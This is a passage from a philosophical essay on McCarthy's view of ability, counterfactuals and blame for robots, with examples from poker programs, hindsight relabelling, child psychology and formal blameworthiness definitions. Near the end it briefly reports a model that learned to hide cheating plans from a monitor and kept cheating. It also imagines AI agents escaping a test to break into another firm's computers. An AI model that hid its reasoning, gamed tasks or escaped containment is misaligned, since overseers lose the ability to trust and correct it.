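Answering the question about today also takes more information than answering the one about tomorrow. Suppose the robot tries both routes many times and learns only that A is late on 37% of days and B on 30%. These figures are enough to choose a route for tomorrow, but they don't show whether the two routes are late on the same days. If B is late only on days when A is late too, the chance that B would have been on time today, when A was late, is 19%. If they are never late on the same day, it is 100%. More deliveries wouldn't narrow this range, because the robot can't take both routes on one day. To narrow it, the robot has to know something about what causes the delays, such as whether the same traffic affects both routes.

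This is a good argument for McCarthy's position. A robot with accurate figures for both routes can choose well every morning without considering what it could have done the day before. But most robots don't start with accurate figures. Suppose ours has always taken route A and has recorded only that it is late on 37 days in 100. If it attributes every delay to the route, it may predict that switching to B would prevent all 37 late deliveries, when it would actually prevent 7.

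It could find this out by trying route B, but it would need about 700 deliveries on each route to detect a difference between 63% and 70% with the reliability researchers usually ask for. If it can instead get traffic reports each evening that show whether the other route was clear, then after 100 days it will have found about seven days on which B would have been on time and A was late, and none the other way round. That is already fairly strong evidence, since seven differences in a row would all favour B by luck only once in 128 times. Comparing the two routes on the same day removes most of the noise from weather, season and everything else that affects both. Considering what could have happened can therefore save the robot many deliveries, provided it has a way to find out what would have happened.

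### Learning from actions not taken

Poker programs have learned in a similar way since Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimisation in 2007. The "regret" for an action is how much better the program would have done by always taking it than by following its current strategy. After each round of calculation, the program adds each action's regret to a running total for that action. It then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their totals, ignoring any totals below zero.

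In one card game, two players each put in one coin and get one card from a deck of three, a jack, a queen and a king. The first player may bet a second coin. The second player can then fold and lose one coin, or call by matching the bet, in which case the player with the lower card loses two coins. Our program is the second player, has the queen, and faces a bet. The first player currently bets half the time with the jack and half the time with the king. In 24 deals, the program will face this decision about four times, twice against each card.

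If the program folds every time, it loses 4 coins. If it calls every time, it wins 4 from the jack, loses 4 to the king, and breaks even. Suppose its earlier totals were 6 for folding and 2 for calling, so it now folds three times out of four. Its current strategy loses 3 coins on average.

| | Fold | Call |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier total | 6 | 2 |
| Current share | 75% | 25% |
| Result of always doing this | −4 | 0 |
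| Regret, compared with −3 | −1 | +3 |
| New total | 5 | 5 |
| New share | 50% | 50% |

The program will now call half the time instead of a quarter. The opponent updates its own strategy the same way. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of each player's strategies over many rounds approaches one that no opponent can exploit. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues used a faster version of the method to essentially solve a two-player form of Texas hold 'em with fixed bet sizes.

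The program calculates how well each action does on average over all the deals, just as the delivery robot compares 63% with 70%. So despite its name, this method does not need a counterfactual about any hand that somebody played. The word "counterfactual" refers to how the program weights each decision later in a hand, which is by how often the cards and the opponent would lead there if the program did everything it could to reach it. This lets the program improve at positions that its current strategy avoids.

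A human player who calls, sees the king and says "I should have folded" makes a true counterfactual claim, but learning only from that hand would be a mistake, because calling is better on average against this opponent.

A program can do these calculations because it has the complete rules of poker. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Can't Reason Why* says that machine learning can answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals only in narrow domains with rules that cannot be broken, such as chess. That judgement dates from 2018, but a delivery robot still faces the same difficulty, because nobody can give it the complete rules of a city.

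Hindsight relabelling gets around the problem by changing the goal instead of the action. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017). Suppose a robot arm tries to push a block to one spot on a table and the block ends up elsewhere. If the robot gets a reward only for success, this attempt teaches it very little. But the same movements would have succeeded if the goal had been the place where the block stopped. The robot therefore stores the attempt a second time with that goal, and learns how to move a block there.

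In one test, a program had to turn a row of ones and zeros into a target row by flipping one digit at a time, with no sign of progress until it matched the target exactly. It could not learn the task for rows of more than 13 digits without relabelling, but with relabelling it succeeded with rows of 50 digits, of which there are about 10¹⁵.

"This would have succeeded if the goal had been different" is an easy counterfactual to judge here, because the block moves in the same way whatever the robot is trying to do, so there are no hidden conditions to infer. Relabeling attempts that involve people would be less safe. If the owner moved a chair because he knew the robot was heading for the kitchen, the same movements might have failed with a different goal, because he might have left the chair where it was.

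Some methods do use all of Pearl's steps. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018), by Lars Buesing and colleagues at DeepMind, describes a program that learned from recorded attempts at a puzzle it could only partly see. The program used each recording to infer the hidden parts of the puzzle, then worked out what would have happened if it had taken other actions. This gave better results than learning from new puzzles generated by its model, because the model was imperfect and the recordings helped to correct it.

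The first step also matters for language models, which usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model has written a story and we want to know how it would have gone if the captain had been given a different name. If we change the name and run the model again, it will make new random choices, and the story may change for reasons unrelated to the name. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), Ivi Chatzi and colleagues, including Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, reuse the random choices behind the original story, so any differences come from the change of name.

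### "You should have passed me the ball"

Pearl disagrees with McCarthy about how much the past matters. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he predicts that robots will have free will, and that the first evidence will be a team of football robots telling each other things like "You should have passed me the ball". Pearl takes "you should have" to mean that the other robot could have controlled whatever urges made it act as it did. He expects better football to follow this kind of talk.

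He has good reason to think it would help, because a robot that was waiting for a pass may know nothing about its teammate's program and so can't say which line to change. It can only say what the teammate should have done and leave the teammate to find the right change. Coaches do the same with human players. "Pass more" would be a poor substitute because it doesn't specify the situation.

Robots can also get this information without talking. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed a training method that compares each player's action with the others it might have taken, while holding its teammates' actions fixed. Suppose a robot shoots from a position where it estimates a 10% chance of a goal from shooting and a 30% chance from passing. It currently shoots 80% of the time from there, so its average chance of a goal is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14, or 14%. Shooting is 4 percentage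 points below that average, so training makes the robot less likely to shoot. This has the same purpose as telling it "you should have passed", but training changes the robot's program directly. The method uses an estimate of the average result instead of the result of the particular shot, so even a lucky goal can count as a mistake.

Siqi Liu and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained simulated humanoid players for two-a-side football. The players learned to pass and divide up the work without talking to each other. So players can improve without this kind of talk, although these needed far more practice than any human team gets. Pearl's argument is stronger for robots from different makers that have only a few matches to learn to play together.

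Such talk is now weaker evidence than it seemed in 2018. Language models readily write "I should have checked that first" because they learned from text in which people often say such things. Their later performance is more informative. In *Reflexion* (2023), Noah Shinn and colleagues had a language model attempt household tasks in a text-based simulation. After each failure, the model wrote a note about what had gone wrong and read it before trying again. In one note, the model wrote that it should have looked for the desk lamp before the mug, and recorded which desk the lamp was on. With up to twelve rounds of this, it completed 130 of 134 tasks.

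The lamp was on the same desk at the next attempt, so what would have worked before was likely to work again. Some of the improvement may have come from remembering where things were. Shinn and colleagues tested this on a question-answering task and found that the notes improved accuracy by about 8 percentage points over showing the model only its previous attempt. But models don't always learn this well from failure, as Barkan and colleagues' experiment with offers of work showed.

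### Pilots and children

People often use the past in the way McCarthy recommended. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe research on the reports that professional pilots wrote after near-accidents. A pilot might write that if he had understood the controller, he would not have started to land, and that from now on he will always repeat instructions back. He uses the counterfactual to identify what to change, then resolves to make that change on future flights. The research also found that pilots who had to answer to superiors drew fewer lessons of this kind, perhaps because being accountable to them made the pilots less willing to think critically about themselves.

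People also seem to use counterfactuals to work out why something happened. In experiments by the psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues, people watched clips in which ball A hit ball B and B went through a gate. Their ratings of whether A caused this correlated at 0.96 with ratings of whether B would have missed the gate without A. Gerstenberg has extended this counterfactual model to several causes at once, to things that failed to happen, and to objects that hold other objects up.

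If the future matters more, we might expect children to learn to think about future alternatives before past ones. Sarah Beck and colleagues (2006) tested this with a toy mouse that could come down either of two slides. Children aged three to six could usually say where the mouse would end up if it went the other way next time, and where it would be if it had gone the other way this time. They found it harder to prepare for both landing places before the mouse came down, and also relatively hard to answer "Could he have gone anywhere else?"

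In the easier questions, the experimenter supplies the alternative and the child follows it through, while in the harder ones the child has to recognize that more than one thing can happen, or could have happened. This difference matters more than whether a question is about the future or the past. A robot that compares its options also needs the second ability, even if it never thinks about the past.

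A child can also answer a counterfactual question correctly without doing Pearl's first step, by relying on a general rule such as "clean shoes leave clean floors." The rule fails if Carol and Max both walk across a clean floor in muddy shoes and the child is asked whether the floor would be clean if Carol had taken hers off. A child who relies on the rule will say yes, forgetting that Max walked there too. Using problems of this kind, Eva Rafetseder and colleagues (2013) found that children aged nine to eleven did no better than six-year-olds, and that only those over about twelve came close to adults. But Angela Nyhout and Patricia Ganea (2019) found that children of four and five could answer similar questions about which blocks had made a box light up. The age at which children succeed therefore depends heavily on the task, and those who failed may have had trouble with the story rather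 than with counterfactuals.

Eimear O'Connor, Teresa McCormack and Aidan Feeney (2014) tested whether regret improves decisions in four experiments with 326 children. A child chose one of two boxes, won a small prize, and then saw a better prize in the other box. The researchers counted children who felt worse after seeing it as experiencing regret. The children later faced the same choice again. Regret and better second choices both first appeared at about age seven. Among six- and seven-year-olds, those who had felt regret switched to the better box more often than those who had not, even after allowing for age and verbal ability.

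O'Connor and colleagues found that differences in memory did not account for the results, even though a child could do well at this task without a counterfactual, just by remembering which box had the better prize. Some children apparently knew where the better prize had been but did not use that knowledge. McCormack and colleagues (2019) later found a similar effect in children who had taken a small prize quickly when they could have waited for a larger one. Those who regretted it were more likely to wait the next time.

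The researchers did not assign children to feel regret, so the feeling may not be what improved their choices. The children who felt regret may have been better at comparing what they got with what they could have had. A robot could make that comparison without feeling sad about the result.

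## What blame and punishment add

The children who regretted their choice of box were judging themselves, but a customer will judge the delivery robot when it arrives late, and will probably mean "it could have taken route B" as a complaint. McCarthy thought we could work out what the robot could have done without deciding whether the complaint is fair. One way to check this is to look for agents that have alternatives but deserve no blame, and then for agents that deserve blame although they had no alternative.

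Many agents have alternatives but are not blamed for what they do. McCarthy counts chess programs as having free will because they compare the consequences of their moves. If a program overlooks a winning move, it could have played that move, and its programmer will want to know why it didn't. People may call the move it played bad, but nobody thinks the program deserves blame or punishment for it.

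Even when far more is at stake than in chess, people can be free of blame for something they could have prevented. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) imagine that Bob can save Tom's life by giving up his own. Bob does nothing and Tom dies. Bob was able to save him, but we don't usually blame people for failing to make such a sacrifice.

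McCarthy wrote that blame needs more structure than choice, such as a distinction between good and bad actions or outcomes. Bello, Licato and Bringsjord, in *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, add self-awareness and self-control. They cite research by Andrew Monroe and colleagues, who found that people judge how free a choice was, and whether to blame someone for it, by whether the person wanted and intended the action and was free of constraints. People seem to make these judgments without any view on determinism.

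One of their examples is a Canadian man named Parks, who drove across town and killed someone while apparently asleep. The courts acquitted him of murder. By McCarthy and Hayes's definition, with the boundary drawn at his nerves, Parks could have stayed in bed, because some series of nerve signals would have kept him there. But he seems to have been unaware of what he was doing, and so to have had no chance to stop himself.

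Bello and colleagues simulated a robot with a similar problem. A virus waits until the robot intends to help an injured comrade, then makes it attack him instead. One version of the robot, which cannot recognize its own actions, carries out the attack, and its own rules for interpreting behaviour imply that it intended both to help and to harm. A second version, which monitors whether its actions come from its own intentions and can stop itself, foils the virus. A chess program can choose a good move without these abilities to monitor and stop itself.

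### Jones and Black

It is harder to find an agent that deserves blame without having had an alternative. Until 1969, almost nobody thought such an agent was possible. According to Vihvelin's *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, both sides of the debate assumed that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. *Responsibility and Control*, an article in the Journal of Philosophy, opens by explaining that this assumption matters because, if responsibility requires the freedom to do otherwise and determinism rules that freedom out, nobody in a deterministic world is responsible for anything.

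In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argued that the shared assumption is false. He begins with a case in which Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones would have given in to the threat, but he acts only because of his original decision. Frankfurt thinks the threat doesn't reduce Jones's responsibility. A critic could reply that Jones did have an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty.

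Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to do a certain thing but prefers not to intervene unless he has to. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones is going to decide against it, Black will use a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain to make him decide in favour. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never acts. Jones could not have done otherwise, but everything happened just as it would have without Black, so it would be strange to excuse Jones because Black was there.

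According to Frankfurt, "I couldn't have done otherwise" is a good excuse only if it explains why the person acted. He proposes that a person is not responsible for an action if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise. Frankfurt includes "only" because of determinism. Even if earlier causes left someone with no alternative, he may also have acted because he really wanted to, and then he can still be responsible.

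Frankfurt notes that a machine could take Black's place. Suppose a supervisor program sits between the delivery robot's route planner and its wheels, and changes any command to take route B into a command to take route A. Today the planner picks A by itself. If we replace the planner's outputs with our own signals, as McCarthy and Hayes would, no signal will get the robot onto route B, so the robot can't take that route. If the supervisor instead works by altering the planner, our signals bypass it and the robot can take route B. On this test, whether Jones had an alternative depends on whether Black would intervene in Jones's decision-making or between his decision and his action. Frankfurt allows for this by inviting readers to give Black whatever methods would remove the ability in their own sense of "could".

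The best-known objection, which Robert Kane and David Widerker developed in the 1980s and 1990s, concerns how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch before he chooses one option and never before he chooses the other. If the twitch guarantees the decision, something has settled the decision before Jones makes it. An incompatibilist will not agree that Jones is responsible unless Jones was free to avoid whatever led to the twitch, in which case he had an alternative earlier. If the twitch doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided differently after it. Either way, the example doesn't give us someone who is clearly responsible and clearly had no alternative.

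Alfred Mele and David Robb replied in 1998 with a case that needs no prediction. Black starts a process in a man's brain that will make him decide at noon to steal a car, unless he decides on his own at noon to steal it. Nothing determines how the man's own thinking will turn out, but it happens to reach that decision at exactly noon, so Black's process has no effect. Critics doubt that the man's own thinking could keep Black's process from having an effect when both are due to produce the same decision at the same instant. Philosophers still disagree about who is right.

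McCarthy's separation of ability from blame holds whether or not Frankfurt is right. If Frankfurt is right, someone can deserve blame without having had an alternative, so ability and blame are more separate than McCarthy claimed. If Frankfurt is wrong, blame requires ability, but we can still define ability first and ask about blame afterwards.

### How much blame for a late delivery?

Computer scientists who define blame formally have mostly taken the old assumption as their starting point. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner ask how much more likely an action made a bad outcome than some other action would have, and then reduce the blame if the other action would have cost the agent more. For an action a, an alternative a′ and an outcome φ:

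```
δ(a, a′, φ)  = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

db(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N
```

Here c is the cost of an action to the agent, and N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. When N is large, cost is a weak excuse. The degree of blameworthiness of a is the highest value of db over all the alternatives.

Before the delivery robot sets off, it has a 37% chance of being late by route A and a 30% chance by route B. If the routes cost the same, the degree of blameworthiness for taking route A is 0.37 − 0.30 = 0.07. If route B has a $5 toll and N is 10, the degree falls to 0.07 × (10 − 5)/10 = 0.035. If N is 100, it is about 0.067. The formula doesn't determine the right value of N, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call somewhat subjective. In Bob's case, δ is 1, but if his life counts as a cost of 100 and N is 101, his degree of blameworthiness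 is about 0.01.

The 0.07 degree of blameworthiness does not depend on how today's delivery turned out. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe blameworthiness as "purely prospective", so a robot that took route A and arrived on time is as blameworthy as one that arrived late. They treat blameworthiness as one of three parts of moral responsibility, along with intention and whether the action caused the outcome. On 30 of the 37 late days, heavy traffic would have delayed the robot on route B as well, so the choice of route didn't cause the delay. The robot didn't intend to be late on any of the 37 days.

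People seem to make a similar distinction. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who found in 2008 that judgments of how wrong an action is depend mostly on what the person believed and intended, while judgments about punishment also depend on what happened.

The definition can use probabilities other than the agent's own. A drunk driver may believe he is unlikely to hit anyone, and a doctor may think a drug is harmless because he was too lazy to read the warnings. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by the probabilities he would have had if he had read the warnings. Similarly, if the delivery robot has never tried route B and assumes that route B is never late, its degree of blameworthiness is 0.37 by its own beliefs but 0.07 by the probabilities in the traffic reports it should have read. So blame involves a standard for what an agent ought to know,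 which McCarthy and Hayes's "can" lacks.

Praise needs a further standard. Suppose Bob could have shot Tom but did nothing. If we put Tom's survival into the formula for blame, Bob gets a degree of 1, yet nobody would praise him for that. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore compare a praiseworthy action with a default, usually doing nothing, and require that the agent intended the good result. They also give more praise when the agent sacrificed more to act. To apply this to a robot, someone has to decide what we expect of it by default.

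They treat Frankfurt's case differently than he does. In their version, Jones poisons a man called Smith. Suppose the poison is certain to work. If Jones didn't poison Smith, Black would have a probability q of getting him killed, and Smith would live if Black failed. Jones's degree of blameworthiness is then 1 − q. If Jones thinks Black would have a 90% chance of success, his blameworthiness is 0.1. If he is certain that Black would succeed, it is 0, even though he intended to kill Smith and did.

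Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable, and defend it with the example of a voter whose candidate the army would install anyway. That seems right for the voter but much less so for the poisoner. Most people would blame a murderer even if he knew that someone else was ready to commit the murder. They might say that he is to blame for poisoning Smith, even if he made no difference to whether Smith died. And if Jones doesn't know that Black is there, then by his own beliefs q is 0 and his degree of blameworthiness is 1.

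### A way to prevent it

A second definition uses no probabilities. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, say that an agent or group is blamable for an outcome if the outcome happened and the agent or group had a strategy to prevent it. For a single agent, we can write this as:

```
blamable(agent, φ)  if and only if  φ is true and can(agent, not φ)
```

The strategy has to prevent φ whatever else happens, so this "can" is very close to McCarthy and Hayes's can-a, in which a fixed sequence of outputs works whatever signals arrive from outside.

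Naumov and Tao start from a 2018 shooting in California, in which a four-year-old boy found a gun and accidentally killed his two-year-old cousin. The police arrested the girl's grandfather, who had the gun. In their model, he could either hide the gun, in which case the girl would live, or leave it out, in which case she might live or die. He did nothing that guaranteed her death, but he is blamable for it because hiding the gun would have guaranteed that she lived.

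By this definition, the delivery robot is not blamable for being late, because route B is sometimes late too and no available choice would guarantee an on-time arrival. If the robot could have left an hour earlier, and doing so would always have prevented the delay, it is fully blamable. This all-or-nothing rule gives odd results when nothing is certain. Suppose one route is late 99% of the time and another 1% of the time. A robot that takes the first for no reason isn't blamable for being late, although it had a far better alternative. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives it a degree of blameworthiness of 0.98. *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (2019) combines the two approaches in a logic where the degree of blameworthiness depends on how large a sacrifice prevention would have required.

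Both definitions have the same problems as the "can" they use. Suppose a patient's medicine is in a combination safe, the care robot doesn't know the combination, and the patient goes without. Some series of turns would have opened the safe, so the robot had a strategy to prevent the harm. In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, Naumov and Tao (2018) adjust the definition for agents with incomplete information by also requiring that the agent knew it had a strategy and knew which one it was. Moore made the same change to "can" when he required that there be a particular action the agent knows will work.

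So these definitions need an account of ability, which can be given without them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say in a footnote that they ignore the debate over determinism and assume that agents always have choices. Their formula takes the list of available actions as given and uses it to calculate blame.

Everyday speech doesn't always separate what is possible from what is permitted. In 2017, Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman asked people whether various events were possible, and found that people who had to answer quickly were more likely to call immoral acts impossible. This suggests that moral views influence which actions people count as open to them. "I cannot go without saying goodbye" uses "cannot" in a similar way, which none of McCarthy and Hayes's cuts explained. A robot's designers can keep the two questions separate by having it check whether an action is possible and then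 whether it is permitted, as Briggs and Scheutz did, but the robot will still have to understand people who say "can't" when they mean "mustn't".

### Punish it or debug it?

Moral judgment is also separate from punishment. In his letter, McCarthy imagines a child saying "It's a bad robot, it kicked my cat". The child is making a moral judgment but may have no opinion on whether robots "are more appropriately punished or debugged". We might want to know whether the robot could have gone round the cat before agreeing with the child, but to decide what to do about the robot, we need to know what would stop it from kicking the cat again.

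In May 1988, contributors to the AI newsletter AIList Digest argued about punishing machines (*AIList V6 #95*). Barry Kort wrote that children may spank a machine that misbehaves, but adults know that it needs to be repaired or redesigned. He asked why we treat people in a less enlightened way. John Nagle replied that some robots should respond to punishment. He argued that a robot needs something like fear and pain to survive in the real world, and that a robot that has them will respond to punishment too. He was building such robots and expected to demonstrate them in about a year.

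One way punishment could change what a robot does is through reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a number after it acts and adjusts itself to get higher numbers in future. If the robot gets −10 for kicking the cat, this may be "punishment" in Nagle's sense, but it is also a way of debugging the program without finding the faulty line. The robot doesn't need to understand that anyone is punishing it.

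A threat works differently, because the robot has to predict the punishment and compare it with the alternatives. Suppose going straight through the cat saves time worth 2 points, and the penalty if someone notices is 10. The robot goes round the cat only if the chance of being noticed is above 20%. The threat depends on the kind of choice McCarthy described, so it would have no effect on a robot that looks up its movements in a fixed table. The robot also remains indifferent to the cat, so it will still kick the cat when nobody is home.

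Something similar has already happened in training. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalized a model for writing down plans to cheat on programming tasks, it learned to hide the plans and often kept cheating. So a designer who can change what a robot wants usually has good reason to do that rather than threaten it. People are much harder to change, which is part of the answer to Kort's question.

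In 2005 McCarthy wrote that he did not know whether "all praise or blame for robots is artificial" and that the matter needed more thought. He allowed that one might praise a robot to get it to do more of the same. He thought blame for people has to take account of human peculiarities that robots don't share. For example, if a man with schizophrenia kills someone he imagines is a CIA agent, a court may find him not guilty by reason of insanity. Nobody would have reason to build a robot with schizophrenia except to imitate the human illness.

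McCarthy also mentions an older legal test of insanity, under which a person was insane if he was unable to understand the nature and consequences of his acts. He says this is essentially his own test for free will. Lawyers who apply it decide about guilt partly by asking whether the person was able to choose by comparing consequences, so McCarthy's notion of choice is already an ingredient of blame here.

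Even if blaming the robot seems pointless, a person or company may still be to blame. Suppose a company is testing some AI agents, and they get out of the test and break into another firm's computers. The company might pause its training and rewrite its safety rules, and its engineers would need to know what the agents were able to do. A government might also investigate whether the company had been careless, whether or not the agents themselves deserve any blame. Its investigators would need to know what the company could have prevented.

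### Planning to stay out of trouble

A robot that lives with people may have to consider blame itself. If customers stop trusting the delivery robot, its owner may lock it in the garage, where it can't deliver anything. It therefore has a reason to consider in advance how people will judge its actions. McCarthy's first claim is that a robot needs "can" in order to choose. If choosing well includes considering people's judgments, this use of "can" might also involve blame.

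Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, build a similar idea into a planner. An agent is passively responsible for an outcome if it happened and the agent could have prevented it with everyone else's actions unchanged. Before acting, the agent checks whether each plan could make it responsible in this sense in any possible situation, and avoids such plans if it can.

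For example, two robots stand at separate tables, and both want both tables lifted. They can't communicate, and neither can guarantee success alone. If the first robot does nothing and the second lifts its table, the first will be responsible for the failure. Lifting its table removes that risk, because if the second then does nothing, the first could not have done anything more. The same reasoning applies to the second robot, so both lift their tables and succeed. Parker and colleagues prove that, in general, if every agent follows a plan that carries no risk of passive responsibility for failure, the group achieves its goal unless the goal was impossible.

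Thinking ahead also helps when nobody is found responsible in hindsight. Suppose three men push a car off a cliff, although two would have been enough. The car would have gone over without any one of them, so none of them is passively responsible. Parker and colleagues add a third notion, contributive responsibility, to cover such cases. But a man thinking ahead doesn't know how many others will push. His own push will be decisive if exactly one other man pushes, so he can foresee that he might be responsible.

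The guarantee holds only if every agent has a risk-free plan, and often none exists. Parker and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars that must both cross a junction within two steps and will collide if they go at the same time. If a car goes on the first step, the other may too. If it waits and goes on the second, the other may do the same. If it waits for both steps, it misses the deadline. Whatever the car does, it could turn out that it should have done something else. The cars need a rule about which one gives way, and they can't get one from foreseeing responsibility.

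This planner does not really predict blame, since Parker and colleagues consider moral responsibility too complex and too disputed for them to define. Their passive responsibility is another combination of an outcome and an ability to prevent it, so the planner works out in advance what it *could have* done. This is a problem for McCarthy's contrast between past and future more than for his separation of "can" from blame. Parker and colleagues also suggested extending the model to agents with several goals or values, and *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) takes up that case.

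To predict when people will actually blame it, a robot needs to know something about them. Suppose customers are used to route A and complain about a late delivery only if the robot went another way. Route B is late less often, but taking it would lead to more complaints. A robot whose goal is to avoid complaints will take route A, and one whose goal is to be on time will take route B. Both robots can take either route, but they differ in the results they expect and prefer. A robot can therefore treat blame as a consequence to predict and plan around, like traffic, and the definition of "can" doesn't need to mention it.

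### Asking for the sake of the future

Six months after McCarthy's letter, Daniel Dennett published an argument that makes the contrast between philosophers and robots look less sharp. *I Could Not Have Done Otherwise So What?* (Dennett 1984) uses an example that, unlike Frankfurt's, doesn't need anyone like Black. When Martin Luther broke with the Church, he supposedly said "Here I stand, I can do no other." He was not trying to avoid blame. He may have been right that his conscience left him no alternative, but we don't excuse him or withhold praise because of that.

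Dennett also asks why we want to know whether someone could have done otherwise. He answers that we want to see what we can learn about the person from the act, so that we know what to expect and whether anything needs to change. Finding out whether the person would act differently in exactly the same circumstances, down to the last atom, wouldn't help, because those circumstances will never come up again.

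An engineer who asks whether a robot could have stopped wants to know how it will behave in future. Suppose the delivery robot drives into a glass door. If a stray particle from space had just flipped a bit in its memory, we might say that the robot could have stopped, meaning that it normally does, and there may be nothing to fix. If it has never been able to see glass, it couldn't have stopped, and it will hit the next glass door too.

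If philosophers ask about the past for the same reason, McCarthy was wrong to contrast their "could have" with the "can" that a robot needs. But Dennett's argument explains why the question is useful better than it explains why everyone asks it. Campbell wanted to know whether a man deserves praise or blame for what he has done, and would still have wanted to know if the man had died the next day. Even if the answer helps us deal with other people, Campbell wasn't asking about that. Whether the man deserves praise or blame, in Campbell's sense, depends on whether the act was wholly his own doing, and predicting anyone's behaviour can't settle that.
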